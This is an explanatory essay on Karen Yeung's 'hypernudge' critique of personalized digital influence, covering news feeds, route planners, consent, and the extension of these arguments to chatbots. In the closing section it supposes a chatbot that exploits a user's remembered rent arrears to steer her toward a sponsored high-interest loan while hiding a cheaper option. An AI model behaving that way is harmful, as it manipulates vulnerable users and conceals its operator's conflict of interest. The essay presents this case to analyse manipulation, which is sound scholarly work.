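# Karen Yeung's "hypernudge" critique of personalized digital influence

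## What a hypernudge is and how it differs from a nudge

A hypernudge is a way of steering choices in which software arranges the options a person sees, using data about that person and many others, and keeps rearranging them as new data arrive. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term in *‘Hypernudge’*, published online in May 2016 and in print in 2017. She wrote years before today's chatbots, and her examples were search engines, route planners and social media feeds. Yeung argued that such systems regulate behavior with unusual power and manipulate the people who use them.

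The "nudge" in "hypernudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their book *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) begins with an invented character, Carolyn, who runs cafeterias for hundreds of schools. She leaves the menus alone and varies only how the food is displayed. Some schools put desserts first and others put them last; some have French fries at eye level and others have carrot sticks. In the example, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent, a figure that illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect, someone who designs or controls how options are arranged and presented to people who are choosing, and they call the arrangement the choice architecture. Carolyn cannot avoid this role because the food has to be placed somewhere, and even a random order would leave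 children at some schools eating worse than those at others.

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behavior without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. They add that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid." Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Yeung quotes the definition but leaves out the added condition, which is an important omission.

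The definition of a nudge doesn't require the choice architect to mean well. Carolyn's friends suggest, among other things, that she maximize profits or favor the suppliers who pay the largest bribes. Either display could still be a nudge, although Thaler and Sunstein recommend only nudges that leave people better off by their own judgment. The choice architects Yeung discusses are mostly companies trying to sell something.

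### Steering by design

Yeung studies regulation and treats nudging as one of its techniques. Scholars in the field often analyze regulation as a control system with three parts, which gather information, set a standard, and change behavior to meet it. A thermostat combines these parts in one device, with a thermometer, a chosen temperature and a switch for the boiler. A legal speed limit divides them among a roadside camera, a statute and a fine.

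Design-based regulation builds a standard into an object or system. Yeung's example is an ignition lock that keeps a car from starting until the occupants have fastened their seatbelts. A surveillance camera alone does not qualify because it only gathers information, and a car alarm does not qualify because it only reacts to a break-in. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, uses drunk driving to show how design-based regulation differs from setting and enforcing a rule. The state can set a legal alcohol limit, test drivers and punish offenders, or it can require a breath-test lock in every car. He summarizes Yeung's reasoning as the claims that nudging is a kind of design-based regulation and that software that recommends options is a kind of nudging.

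This vocabulary does not fit companies perfectly. Yeung borrows the legal scholar Julia Black's definition of regulation as pursuing a *publicly stated* objective, but a firm that ranks posts to sell more advertising may never tell its users that this is its objective. However, Yeung's comparison depends on the three-part cycle, which does not require the objective to be public.

Yeung's account leaves out a large class of software, automated decision systems, which issue the outcome themselves. A ticket machine dispenses a ticket, or a payday lender's website approves or refuses a loan, and the customer supplies only the required data. Yeung treats this as a coercive kind of design. A decision-guidance system suggests or ranks options and leaves the final choice to the person. Google, for example, ranks hundreds of thousands of pages in response to a query, with paid listings in the most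 prominent places. The searcher is free to read the fortieth page of results but will probably look at only the first one or two. Only decision guidance can nudge, since a nudge needs someone who still has a choice to make. That person may be an official, as Yeung also counts predictive policing software, which identifies high-risk people or places and so helps officers decide where to inspect.

### The speed hump and the route planner

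Yeung explains what is new about these systems by comparing two ways of influencing a driver. The first is a speed hump, whose standard is fixed when it is built. It needs no police officer because it automatically jolts anyone who drives over it too fast, but a driver willing to accept the jolt and possible damage to the car can ignore it. It also makes no exception for ambulances. In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (2022), the behavioral economist Stuart Mills questions whether a speed hump is a nudge at all. He points out that a damaged car is a real cost and that a sign asking drivers to slow down might be a better example.

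Suppose a driver using Google Maps sees an instruction to turn left but drives straight on. The software gathers information from the phone's position, which shows that the car has left the route, and from live data on where traffic is building up. It then resets the standard by working out the fastest way to the destination from the car's new position, which changes the "right" next turn. Finally, it displays that turn to try to change what the driver does. If the driver ignores this instruction too, the cycle repeats, with no jolt or fine at any point. Unlike the hump, which holds all vehicles to one standard until a road crew removes it, the route planner can set a new standard for a single car every few seconds.

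In this example, the driver chose the destination, and Google chose how to get there and perhaps gained some data. Yeung's other cases are less comfortable because the choice architect chooses the goal as well as the means.

Yeung describes data as flowing in three directions. Data about a person's behavior change that person's choice environment, as when a driver misses a left turn and the navigation app changes the next instruction. Data also go to the choice architect, who can store them and put them to other uses. Trends across all users then change what each one sees, so the app may send a driver down a side street because other drivers are stuck in a jam. Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for this kind of nudging, which is personalized, continuously updated, and based on correlations that no unaided person could spot.

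Yeung also argues that hypernudges differ from nudges in scale. A speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, so she concludes that Facebook's power is many orders of magnitude greater than that of whoever installs the humps. This follows if power means the number of people affected, but experiments are needed to determine how much the change influences each person.

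Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the service, is her fullest illustration of selection. She reports that the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which fifth they saw. Yeung took these numbers from a July 2015 Time article, *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*, but Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* had already reported them in August 2013, citing the engineer in charge of the ranking. According to Time, the software showed more pictures to people who clicked on pictures, and Facebook changed it two or three times a week. The ranking fits the definition of a nudge because it moved posts down without removing them, and a user who kept scrolling would eventually reach every post by a friend.

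Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook now selects posts. A first model picks roughly 500 posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. Further models predict how the user will respond, and the system orders the posts by a relevance score. Suggested posts from elsewhere come from a separate system. The figure of 500 does not update Yeung's 300, because it counts the posts the software scores rather than the posts a user sees. Facebook still selects posts as Yeung described, and still uses past behavior to do so. One signal Meta lists is how often a user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the previous seven days.

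### Is personalization enough?

Yeung describes hypernudges as nimble, unobtrusive, potent and highly personalized, but never defines them precisely enough to settle borderline cases. Mills thinks this is one reason behavioral scientists have rarely used the term. He examines each supposed feature of a hypernudge and asks whether ordinary nudges lack it.

Personalization fails the test because fitting a nudge to a person need not take much data or computing. Nudge theorists wanted personalization because of what Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity: a nudge that helps people on average can still harm some of them, as a speed hump does when it slows an ambulance. Fitting the nudge to the person would reduce the harm. Mills gives the example of text messages that reminded American high school students to apply for federal financial aid. Students who had not begun the form got a message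 to begin, those partway through got a message to finish, and those who had finished got a message to check that they had the supporting documents. Sending these messages took a texting system that the school districts already owned and a short script that read the status of each application.

The American Educational Research Association's *Text-based “Nudges” to High School Seniors from School Counselors Boost Financial Aid* (2019) describes a trial of the messages in 66 Texas high schools in spring 2015. Counselors at 39 of the schools, chosen at random, sent weekly texts. In Brookings' *The gift of time*, the researchers stress that their partners had regularly updated records of whether each student had submitted the form, completed it, or been asked to verify family income. The messages were personal and changed as the student made progress. Mills still refuses to call them a hypernudge,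 which seems right because a weekly reminder is very different from a news feed.

Mills argues that the texts lack speed and breadth. They changed weekly, which suits a form that takes months, and responded only to the student's own progress. Google Maps changes its instructions as the car moves and also draws on other people's journeys. Speed and prediction support each other, because a nudge that changes more often yields more feedback, and a nudge needs more feedback to fit one person at one moment. He therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback."

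Read literally, the definition covers the student texts, because they formed a series that changed over the spring in response to what the student had done. Mills excludes them through his surrounding remarks about real-time change and multiple streams of data, which are both matters of degree. Yeung's three directions arguably exclude them better, because the script used each student's own status and could not adjust one student's message based on what thousands of others were doing. Beermann (2025), in *The Three Waves of Digital Nudging*, similarly separates static, personalized and dynamic nudging, and the texts would probably fall somewhere between the last two.

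The word "system" is the more valuable part of Mills's proposal because it treats a hypernudge as an arrangement of nudges rather than an especially strong nudge. Each nudge in the system can be easy and cheap to refuse, as Thaler and Sunstein require, even though the system as a whole is not. Yeung's definition omits this requirement, so it provides no way to express the difference.

Mills also puts the working of such a system into a formula:

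p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, …N)

The left side is the probability that a person does what the choice architect wants, such as clicking on a post. The letters on the right are inputs, which might include the time of day, the person's past clicks and the behavior of similar users, and N means there can be any number of them. The function f turns the inputs into a probability. Mills contrasts this equation with a much simpler model, Score = Ax + By + Cz, in which x, y and z might be a post's recency, its "likes" and its similarity to earlier reading, and A, B and C are weights that add up to 100 percent. A user could understand that model and even set the weights. With machine learning, f may not be a sum or anything else a user could follow.

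Mills's formula omits a step, in which the system must compare possible arrangements and display the one with the highest probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 4 percent chance of clicking if a video is at the top of the feed and a 6 percent chance if a friend's photo is. The system puts the photo on top. This is a hypernudge in form, yet the user does not click 94 percent of the time. The formula describes the system's goal but not how often the system achieves it, so the definition does not require a hypernudge to be powerful.

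### Three burdens

If the arrangement as a whole is hard to refuse, anyone who tries to refuse it faces burdens, which Mills divides into those of avoidance, understanding and experimentation.

A hypernudge differs most sharply from a single nudge when a person ignores it. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who crosses it at full speed, while a driver who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions until the car is back on a recommended route or the driver switches the program off.

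Repeated prompts can make a person much more likely to give in at least once, even if each prompt is no stronger than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 70 percent chance of resisting any one prompt. The chance of resisting five independent prompts is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the chance of giving in at least once rises from 30 percent with one prompt to 83 percent with five.

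That result depends heavily on the assumption that responses to the prompts are independent. If 70 people in every hundred always refused and the other 30 always accepted, the first prompt would have the same success rate, but the next four would persuade no one new, and 70 percent would never give in. Real people presumably fall between these extremes. Some tire of refusing and others become more determined to refuse, while a system that learns from each refusal may return with a better prompt. The calculation also treats a single acceptance as decisive, which makes sense for a purchase or a change of privacy setting but much less for watching one more video.

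People lose little by switching off a route planner, but leaving Facebook can mean losing touch with people. Mills cites the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing for the view that nobody can escape a hypernudge without quitting the service. That is now too strong, at least for Facebook, because Meta offers a "Following" view that shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. How easily users can stay in such a view became the subject of a lawsuit in the Netherlands under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the dispute as being about how hard it was to find the feed without profiling and save it as a permanent choice. The Amsterdam court found that Meta put users back on the curated feed whenever they closed the app or moved to another section of it (AFP, *Meta must ease access to non-profiled timeline*,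 2025), and gave the company two weeks to provide direct and easy access to an alternative. Meta appealed and lost on 11 March 2026, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), the organization that had brought the case. Users could therefore leave the curated feed without quitting Facebook, but they had to do so again each time they opened the app, which is close to the burden that Mills described.

The burden of understanding falls on anyone who wants to know why they are shown a particular option. Mills reports that a journalist's analysis in 2014 could account for about three-quarters of the variation in Facebook's ranking with just five variables, though he doubts that the statistics would survive scrutiny. A year earlier, the engineer in charge of the ranking had put the number of variables as high as 100,000. Giving users a few controls would only partly help, because if a hundred variables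 feed the score and users can adjust five, someone at the company has still decided which five. Other people's "likes" also affect a user's feed, without either side seeing how. In a 2013 study by the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios, described in Time, 62 percent of the 40 participants did not know that Facebook filtered their feed at all. The sample was small and the finding is old, but people who are unaware of a ranking can hardly allow for it. Mills expects that even those who do know will often find it easier to follow the suggestion than to work out where it came from.

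The burden of experimentation arises because nobody can write down f in advance. The choice architect has to gather a great deal of data and try things on people to find out which data help and which arrangements work. Some of those people get a worse arrangement so that the system can improve. Mills cites reports that Google Maps has sent drivers along slower routes to collect data on poorly mapped roads, and that TikTok periodically shows users videos they may not like in order to learn more about them. According to Time, Facebook's engineers were continually running several experiments on about 1 percent of users, and rolled the successful ones out to everyone. Carolyn also experimented on schoolchildren, but she could stop once she knew where to put the carrots, whereas a system that adjusts to each person, and to each change in that person, always has more to test.

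## Why Yeung calls hypernudging manipulative and consent insufficient

Something can be hard to refuse without being wrong, so the burdens that Mills describes do not by themselves condemn hypernudging. Yeung condemns it with an argument that has four main premises, though she does not number them:

1. Hypernudges exploit weaknesses in how people think, and so get around deliberation.
2. Accepting a privacy notice is not meaningful consent to the use of one's data.
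3. Even valid consent to the use of data does not waive a separate right not to be deceived.
4. Theories based on consent miss a further harm, to people's development as individuals and to democracy.

If premise 1 is true, hypernudging wrongs people unless they have agreed to it. According to premises 2 and 3, they have not agreed, and according to premise 4, hypernudging causes a harm that agreement would not remove.

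### Premise 1: Hypernudges get around deliberation

Yeung had already made this complaint about ordinary nudges in a 2012 article, "Nudge as Fudge." She models an autonomous decision as one that a competent, fully informed person thinks through and can justify with their own reasons. Many nudges don't rely on this kind of reasoning. People tend to take whatever is most prominent, so a choice architect can steer them toward salad by putting it in front of the lasagna, without giving them a reason to eat it. She regards this as contempt for people's ability to run their own affairs. Her paper on hypernudging makes three separate charges.

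One charge is that the motive is illegitimate, since the choice architect may not be acting in the user's interests. Yeung's example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions they saw changed what they posted. Critics called it mass emotional manipulation and complained that Facebook had not told the users. Facebook replied that it was trying to make the feed more relevant and engaging, but its chief technology officer later admitted that the company had mishandled the study and announced a new internal review process. The example doesn't fit the charge very well, because wanting to improve a product is hardly illegitimate and the critics' main complaint was about secrecy. A feed designed to keep people looking at advertisements would show the conflict of interest more clearly.

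Yeung also makes a charge of deception, which she thinks applies even when the choice architect means well. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, shows why good ends might not be enough. It discusses rules that make everyone an organ donor unless they object, and borrows Yeung's phrase "the cultivation of inauthentic virtues." A British task force that advised against such a rule had heard from transplant patients who needed to know that donors had given their organs freely. Someone who becomes a donor because they never got around to objecting does some good, but has not freely given their organs.

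Yeung's remaining objection is that hypernudges are opaque. Anyone can see how a cafeteria display is arranged, but a ranking produced by machine learning is hard to interpret even with full access, and companies usually protect it as a trade secret.

The route planner is an obvious problem for premise 1. Google Maps has traffic data that the driver lacks, so following its directions is a sensible decision that the driver could easily defend. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues more generally that nudging is compatible with reasoning well. Many mental shortcuts are good rules, and people can drop them when they see a better way to decide. For example, clicking on the first search result makes sense if it is usually the best. But Parmer also warns that a designer can use people's ability to guide themselves to lead them toward the designer's own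 ends. If a search engine sells the top position without telling users, they reason just as well as before, and the company profits from that reasoning. The choice architect's goal therefore matters more than whether the user deliberated.

Yeung (2018), in *Five fears about mass predictive personalisation in an age of surveillance capitalism*, similarly contrasts personalized services with a Savile Row tailor. The client chooses the tailor and describes the suit, which may be nothing like the client's other clothes. A personalized service guesses what people want, often offers it before they ask, and serves whatever goal its owner sets. By this comparison, the route planner is closer to the tailor than to the news feed, because the driver enters the destination. It therefore illustrates how hypernudges work, but it is a poor example of manipulation except when Google sends drivers on slower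 routes to collect data.

In the same article, Yeung considers the objections that customers can ignore an offer and that shops have always arranged their goods to sell more. She answers that personalized systems are subtler and more powerful, and that they intentionally exploit mental shortcuts. But a supermarket that puts chocolate beside the checkout exploits mental shortcuts just as intentionally. Her answer therefore depends on her claim that personalized systems are more powerful, which only experiments can settle.

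The deception charge also relies on the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark." Against this, Mills cites five studies, including a field experiment on healthy food at a train station, as evidence that nudges still work when people know about them. If so, a nudge does not need to deceive anyone. This evidence does less to weaken the claim about deliberation, since a shopper can know why the chocolate is there and still pick it up without thinking. Mills knows of no study that tested a disclosed hypernudge, and a disclosure would be harder to write for a system that keeps changing. He also suspects that Yeung's complaint about hiddenness is really about nudging in general.

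In his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein accepts that some well-meant nudges are manipulative and can undermine autonomy, but argues that most are not. He thinks a convincing ethical objection is less likely when a nudge has legitimate ends and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. A company's secret ranking is neither transparent nor open to scrutiny, whatever its ends, so this defense hardly applies to the systems that worry Yeung.

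### Premise 2: Accepting a privacy notice is not meaningful consent

Data protection law relies heavily on notice and consent, a model in which users authorize the use of their data by accepting a disclosed policy. Yeung draws on a large body of criticism of this model. The best-known problem is that hardly anyone reads the policies. She cites an estimate that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day.

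Reading privacy notices would not make consent sufficient, because a person deals with hundreds of companies and the harm often comes from combining many disclosures that each seem trivial. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox" in which a notice detailed enough to inform users would overwhelm them, while one short enough to read would leave out what they need to know. Defaults and page design also strongly influence privacy choices. The company asking for consent designs the page, so it can use nudges there to get people to agree to further nudging.

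The deepest problem with consent is that a company is supposed to say why it is collecting data when it collects them, but much of the value of large datasets comes from uses nobody has thought of yet. Facebook argued that the users in its emotion experiment had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung answers that the users could not reasonably have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it either when it wrote the terms.

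A defender of the model could reply that people often make binding agreements without reading them. Someone who has used Facebook for ten years presumably knows that it makes money from advertising and personal data, and their continued use may be better evidence of consent than a single click. This reply is reasonable for uses of data that are common knowledge, but much weaker for unforeseen uses, and for the ranking itself if many users do not know it exists.

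A more practical defense of consent is that companies could ask for it again whenever they have a new purpose. Yeung accepts that Facebook could have notified the affected users before the experiment and let them opt out. That would work for one study, but a company that always has several experiments running would have to keep asking, and users would soon accept those requests without reading them, too.

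### Premise 3: Consent to data use does not authorize deception

Yeung argues that even a user who validly consents to the collection and use of their data has a separate right not to be deceived, because deception is a way of controlling people without their agreement. A company would need specific consent to deceive, and she uses three imaginary notices to work out what such consent would require.

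The first example is a sign at the entrance to a cafeteria. It explains that many customers want to eat healthy food but find it hard to choose, so the manager has displayed healthier items more prominently to encourage them to do so. Yeung thinks the sign may remove the manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but would probably also make the nudge less effective. The manager would then have to choose between honesty and effectiveness. The studies that Mills cites suggest that disclosure may weaken nudges only slightly or not at all, which would help the manager but leave companies with less excuse for secrecy.

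The other two notices concern what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls digital gerrymandering, in which a platform uses its control of the feed to influence how people vote. In one, Facebook states that its algorithm is meant to promote the company's commercial success. Yeung finds this inadequate because nobody reading it would learn that Facebook was interfering with political information. In the other, Facebook states that the algorithm is meant to make users favor the candidates Facebook favors. Users who object can then leave, and those who stay might count as having given "second-order consent."

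The idea comes from David Wendler's work on deception in medical and behavioral research. People cannot agree to a specific deception after hearing all the details, because it would no longer deceive them, but they can agree to a kind of deception without knowing the details. For example, a volunteer might join a psychology study after learning that the researchers will hide its real purpose. Similarly, a Facebook user could know that the feed leaves out some political information without knowing which posts are missing.

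Yeung does not think second-order consent would solve the problem in practice, because people would not read this notice either and many feel unable to do without the service. She does not mention here that users also cannot consent for other people. The volunteer in a psychology study accepts a risk to themselves, but an election result binds people who never used Facebook.

The main weakness of premise 3 is that many hypernudges don't deceive anyone in the ordinary sense of causing a false belief. A searcher who thinks Google ranked pages purely by relevance, when it favored its own services, believes something false, but a user who sees a friend's vacation photo at the top of the feed need not. Yeung replies that leaving out relevant information can also deceive people, and that they can hardly ever detect it. This reply covers the election case and biased search results, but it is less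 convincing for a feed that puts the most tempting posts first. Yeung herself describes hypernudges as manipulative "if not straightforwardly deceptive," and this hesitation matters because she invokes a right against deception.

### Premise 4: Consent theory misses a further harm

Facebook designs features to keep people logged in, since longer visits mean more advertising. Yeung thinks that if Facebook disclosed this and users properly agreed, liberal political theory would offer no grounds for complaint. Liberals respect people's choices about their own lives because the choices are theirs, and they do not usually object when someone else's actions narrow the options. In an example Yeung borrows, a customer who takes the last seat at a bar does nothing wrong, even though the next customer must stand or drink elsewhere.

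Yeung finds a different view in science and technology studies and surveillance studies, where researchers doubt that people have a fixed self, independent of their surroundings, that simply chooses among options. On their account, technology helps shape what people notice and how they understand themselves. The classic image of surveillance is Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison in which inmates behave well because a guard might be watching. Yeung describes hypernudging as a more seductive kind of control that works without fear, by continually offering people things they respond to. She worries that people living in such an environment will have fewer of the shared, varied and unexpected experiences they need to develop as individuals and take part in democratic debate.

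Yeung compares users to gamblers. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found that American casinos use data to adapt their floor plans and machines in order to "give players what they want." She called the relationship "asymmetric collusion," in which the gambler takes part willingly but the casino knows far more and makes most of the gains. Yeung thinks that people similarly accept constant surveillance in return for convenience, and that their consent is closer to a compulsive gambler's than to a free person's. The comparison explains how someone can want each step and still end up worse off overall. But most gamblers are not compulsive, and Yeung gives no evidence of how many users resemble those who are.

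Danaher doubts that Yeung needs to go beyond liberalism, which he considers "pretty capacious." Yeung's later work supports him, because in *Five fears* she relies on the liberal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that autonomy requires a range of acceptable options as well as the ability to choose. She applies this view to people whom profiling excludes, citing a study by Carnegie Mellon researchers in which men saw advertisements for high-paying jobs six times as often as women did. A woman who never sees the advertisement has lost an option and cannot know it. Raz's theory can explain why this is wrong, so the harm in premise 4 may be real even if Yeung is mistaken that liberals cannot recognize it.

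A different objection comes from the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who argued in 2006 that biased search results are not a concern because competitors will appear that serve users better. Yeung replies that users cannot switch in response to a bias they cannot detect, and that a few huge companies dominate the market. *Hypernudging in the changing European regulatory landscape for digital markets* (Morozovaite, 2023) likewise finds that market mechanisms seem to have fallen short in Europe. Goldman's argument is probably stronger for search than for social media, because anyone can type the same query into two search engines, but no rival can show a user the same friends' posts. If the gambling comparison is right, competition could make things worse by rewarding whichever company is best at keeping people hooked.

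### Is there a test for legitimate hypernudges?

Yeung calls for enforceable limits, accountability for algorithms and public participation in their design, but does not give a test for separating acceptable hypernudges from unacceptable ones. Her three charges would often lead to different judgments of the same system. A secret system that helped people stop smoking would have an acceptable motive but still be opaque, while a formula for maximizing advertising revenue would be objectionable on motive even if it were published.

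Yeung's next papers did not settle the matter. Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, widened the subject to all systems that manage risk or change behavior by continually computing knowledge from data. She sorts them into eight types using three questions: whether the standard is fixed or adaptive, whether monitoring uses historic data or predictions, and whether the system acts automatically or only recommends. A hypernudge would be an adaptive recommender, usually a predictive one. The scheme is useful for describing systems, but good and bad ones can fall under the same type. Ulbricht and Yeung (2022), in *Algorithmic regulation*, later recommended careful analysis of particular systems in their own settings.

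Other authors have suggested more definite lines. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, oppose hypernudging children because their preferences and ways of thinking are still developing. This position is easy to state but doesn't settle which hypernudges are acceptable for adults. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) argues that autonomy requires people to be able to act for good reasons that fit their commitments and plans. A route planner would normally meet both conditions, but a feed that keeps someone scrolling when they meant to go to bed would not. This is close to what Yeung needs, although an outsider would often struggle to identify a person's commitments.

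### What continuous adaptation adds

Lanzing, who studies fitness trackers and similar devices, argues that a hypernudge is more than a stronger nudge, and that the moral objection to it is therefore more than a stronger version of the old one. Mills takes the features of dynamism, predictive capacity and hiddenness from her work. Lanzing compares these features with three safeguards that Thaler proposed in 2015: a nudge should be transparent and never misleading, opting out should be as easy as possible, and there should be good reason to believe that the nudge benefits the person.

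Because the nudging is hidden, users may notice neither the nudge nor the commercial interest behind it, so the transparency safeguard fails. Hiddenness also weakens the third safeguard, since nobody outside the company can check whose benefit the system serves. All three features make the nudges harder to avoid, which weakens the safeguard of easy opting out.

Lanzing also argues that most critics, including Yeung, focus on informational privacy, which is control over who has one's data. Hypernudging also threatens decisional privacy, which is freedom from unwanted interference in one's decisions. What counts as interference depends on the relationship, so a partner may comment on how someone raises their children, but a boss should not. Lanzing imagines software that advises a user to drink less and recommends self-help books, nearby doctors and insurance policies. The user can ignore the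 advice and so keeps their autonomy, but a company with something to sell has intruded on a decision about health. In *Five fears*, Yeung cites this argument with apparent approval.

The drinking example does not quite show what adaptation adds, because an insurer could intrude in the same way with one unwanted letter. Lanzing argues more convincingly that the feedback cycle links the two kinds of privacy, since each interference with a decision also yields data for the next. Adaptation also makes it harder to learn from experience. A shopper who notices the chocolate by the checkout can look away next time, but someone who learns to ignore one kind of notification may get a different kind the next day. Adaptation therefore makes a moral difference as well as strengthening the influence, because it weakens people's ability to protect themselves by reflecting on what has influenced them.

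Lanzing answers three objections. The first is that it is fair to give up data in exchange for a device that helps people reach their own goals. She agrees that such devices could support autonomy, but not while a company interferes for reasons that users do not know and would not expect. The second is that users have consented. She replies that they often formed their expectations earlier, and that a company may later change its policies or buy the small firm they originally trusted. The third is that anyone who objects can stop using the device. Lanzing points out that employers and insurers increasingly press people to wear trackers, that alternatives which respect privacy may cost more, and that telling individuals to quit makes them responsible for a political problem. This last answer is strong when an insurance premium depends on wearing the tracker, but much weaker when someone bought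 it for fun and could easily stop using it.

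## How ethicists and lawyers applied the argument to generative AI

A chatbot writes its own material, whereas the search engines and news feeds that Yeung wrote about select from what other people have made. It can respond to each doubt a user raises about a suggestion. It may also remember what the user told it last month, and in a companion app it does all this in the character of a friend. It can therefore adapt to a person more closely than a ranking can. But a system that can argue can also give people good reasons, which makes part of Yeung's case harder to apply.

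### What conversation adds

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give three reasons to think chatbots bring new risks. A chatbot can adjust its strategy to each reply, a long conversation can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review. Nobody reviews each user's news feed either, but other people can read the posts in it, while usually only the user reads a private conversation with a chatbot.

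People also tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine. In *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations* (2025), Mooij and Puri, two legal scholars at Tilburg, think the main dangers are that users trust chatbots with almost any question and respond to them as if they were people. They blame both habits on developers' design choices. The Tyee's *AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026) contrasts chatbots with a used-car salesman, whose profit motive is obvious and whom the customer can walk away from.

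Yeung's three flows of data still describe much of how chatbots use data. What a user says changes what the chatbot says next, and the company can store the conversation for other uses. If the company trains its next model on many people's conversations, those people also affect what each user reads, though more slowly than drivers affect one another through Google Maps. Mills's definition also fits, because a chatbot's suggestions change over time and in response to feedback.

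The word "nudge" fits chatbots less well. Suppose someone asks whether to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it, and the chatbot works out what each would cost per year. The answer may change the person's mind, but it does so through the kind of deliberation that hypernudges supposedly bypass. Premise 1 of Yeung's argument therefore applies only to some chatbot conversations, and much of the later debate is about which ones.

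Other authors extended the argument to chatbots, and many of them never use Yeung's term. Some who do have changed its meaning slightly. Cornell Policy Review's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* defines a hypernudge as an "AI-driven dynamic intervention," whereas Yeung wrote of Big Data. Its example is still one of ranking, in which Amazon recommends deals based on a shopper's searches.

A benign system from April 2026 is closer to what the extension describes. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) presents a dashboard that encourages people to save electricity at home. Users enter their appliances and hours of use while the software records their clicks, hesitations and facial expressions. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then estimates whether the user is thinking intuitively or analytically, how ready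 they are to change, and how much attention they have to spare. It uses these estimates to choose one of 23 nudging strategies, write a message and explain to the user why they received it. The user's thumbs up or down informs the next choice.

Fifteen people tried the dashboard for 20 to 30 minutes each. On average, they rated the nudges 4.73 out of 5 for being helpful and appropriate, and the explanations 4.27. Santilli and colleagues also report a positive emotional effect, but the evidence is very weak. The software's estimated probability that a face showed happiness rose from 0.00017 to 0.0005. The study shows that such a system can be built, but it does not show that the system works, because it had no control group and did not measure energy savings.

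In the design, a separate module checks every message for ethical problems before the user sees it, and one of the software architects who reviewed the plan praised this separation. In the prototype, however, the check consists of instructions added to the language model's prompts, so the same model writes the nudges and checks them. An electricity company could use the same profiling and 23 strategies to generate messages that sell a more expensive tariff.

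### When does a chatbot manipulate?

Suppose a chatbot remembers from past chats that a user has fallen behind on her rent. When she asks how to pay for a €1,000 car repair, it recommends a loan from a lender that pays the chatbot's owner for each new customer, and adds that she could lose her job without a car. At 30 percent a year, repaid in 12 monthly installments, the loan would cost her about €170 in interest, compared with about €55 at a credit union charging 10 percent. The chatbot doesn't mention the credit union or the lender's payment to its owner.

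Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The loan offer seems to qualify, since the payment is hidden and the unpaid rent makes her vulnerable. If the company added the word "sponsored," she would know that someone was paying, but not that the chatbot chose this offer because of something she said in March. Whether the influence would still be covert depends on what has to be hidden, which the definition doesn't specify.

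The philosopher Michael Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may manipulate buyers who know what the agent is doing. A company that makes a subscription exhausting to cancel manipulates customers who are aware of it. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden will lead to training users to spot it, when it would be better to regulate the manipulator.

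Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose method is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the other person. A manipulator may simply not care whether an effective method also helps the person see what matters, even without wanting to mislead anyone. This definition suits software because it doesn't require the system to have intentions. If a chatbot mentions a customer's job because that sentence sells loans, it functions manipulatively even if no employee thought of the sentence.

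As a rough test, Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the loan case, an investigator could remove the lender's payment and ask the same model the same question. If the credit union now appears at the top of the answer, the payment probably explains why it was missing before. Klenk admits that his account could classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the account useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

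El-Sayed and colleagues judge the output instead. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs or behavior by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Although Susser is a co-author, this definition of manipulation requires neither intention nor secrecy. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. The remark about losing a job is similarly mixed, since it may well be true and relevant but also frightens someone who is trying to compare interest rates.

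The accounts disagree when the chatbot behaves well for a bad reason. Suppose it discloses the payment, states the interest rate, lists the credit union and leaves her job out of it, but only because the company's tests found that candor sells the most loans. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would probably not object, because very little is hidden, and El-Sayed and colleagues would call it rational persuasion. Klenk would still call it manipulation. That seems too harsh, since the customer has the information she needs to refuse. But Klenk has noticed that the chatbot will stop being candid as soon as another approach sells more loans, which we would miss if we judged only the output.

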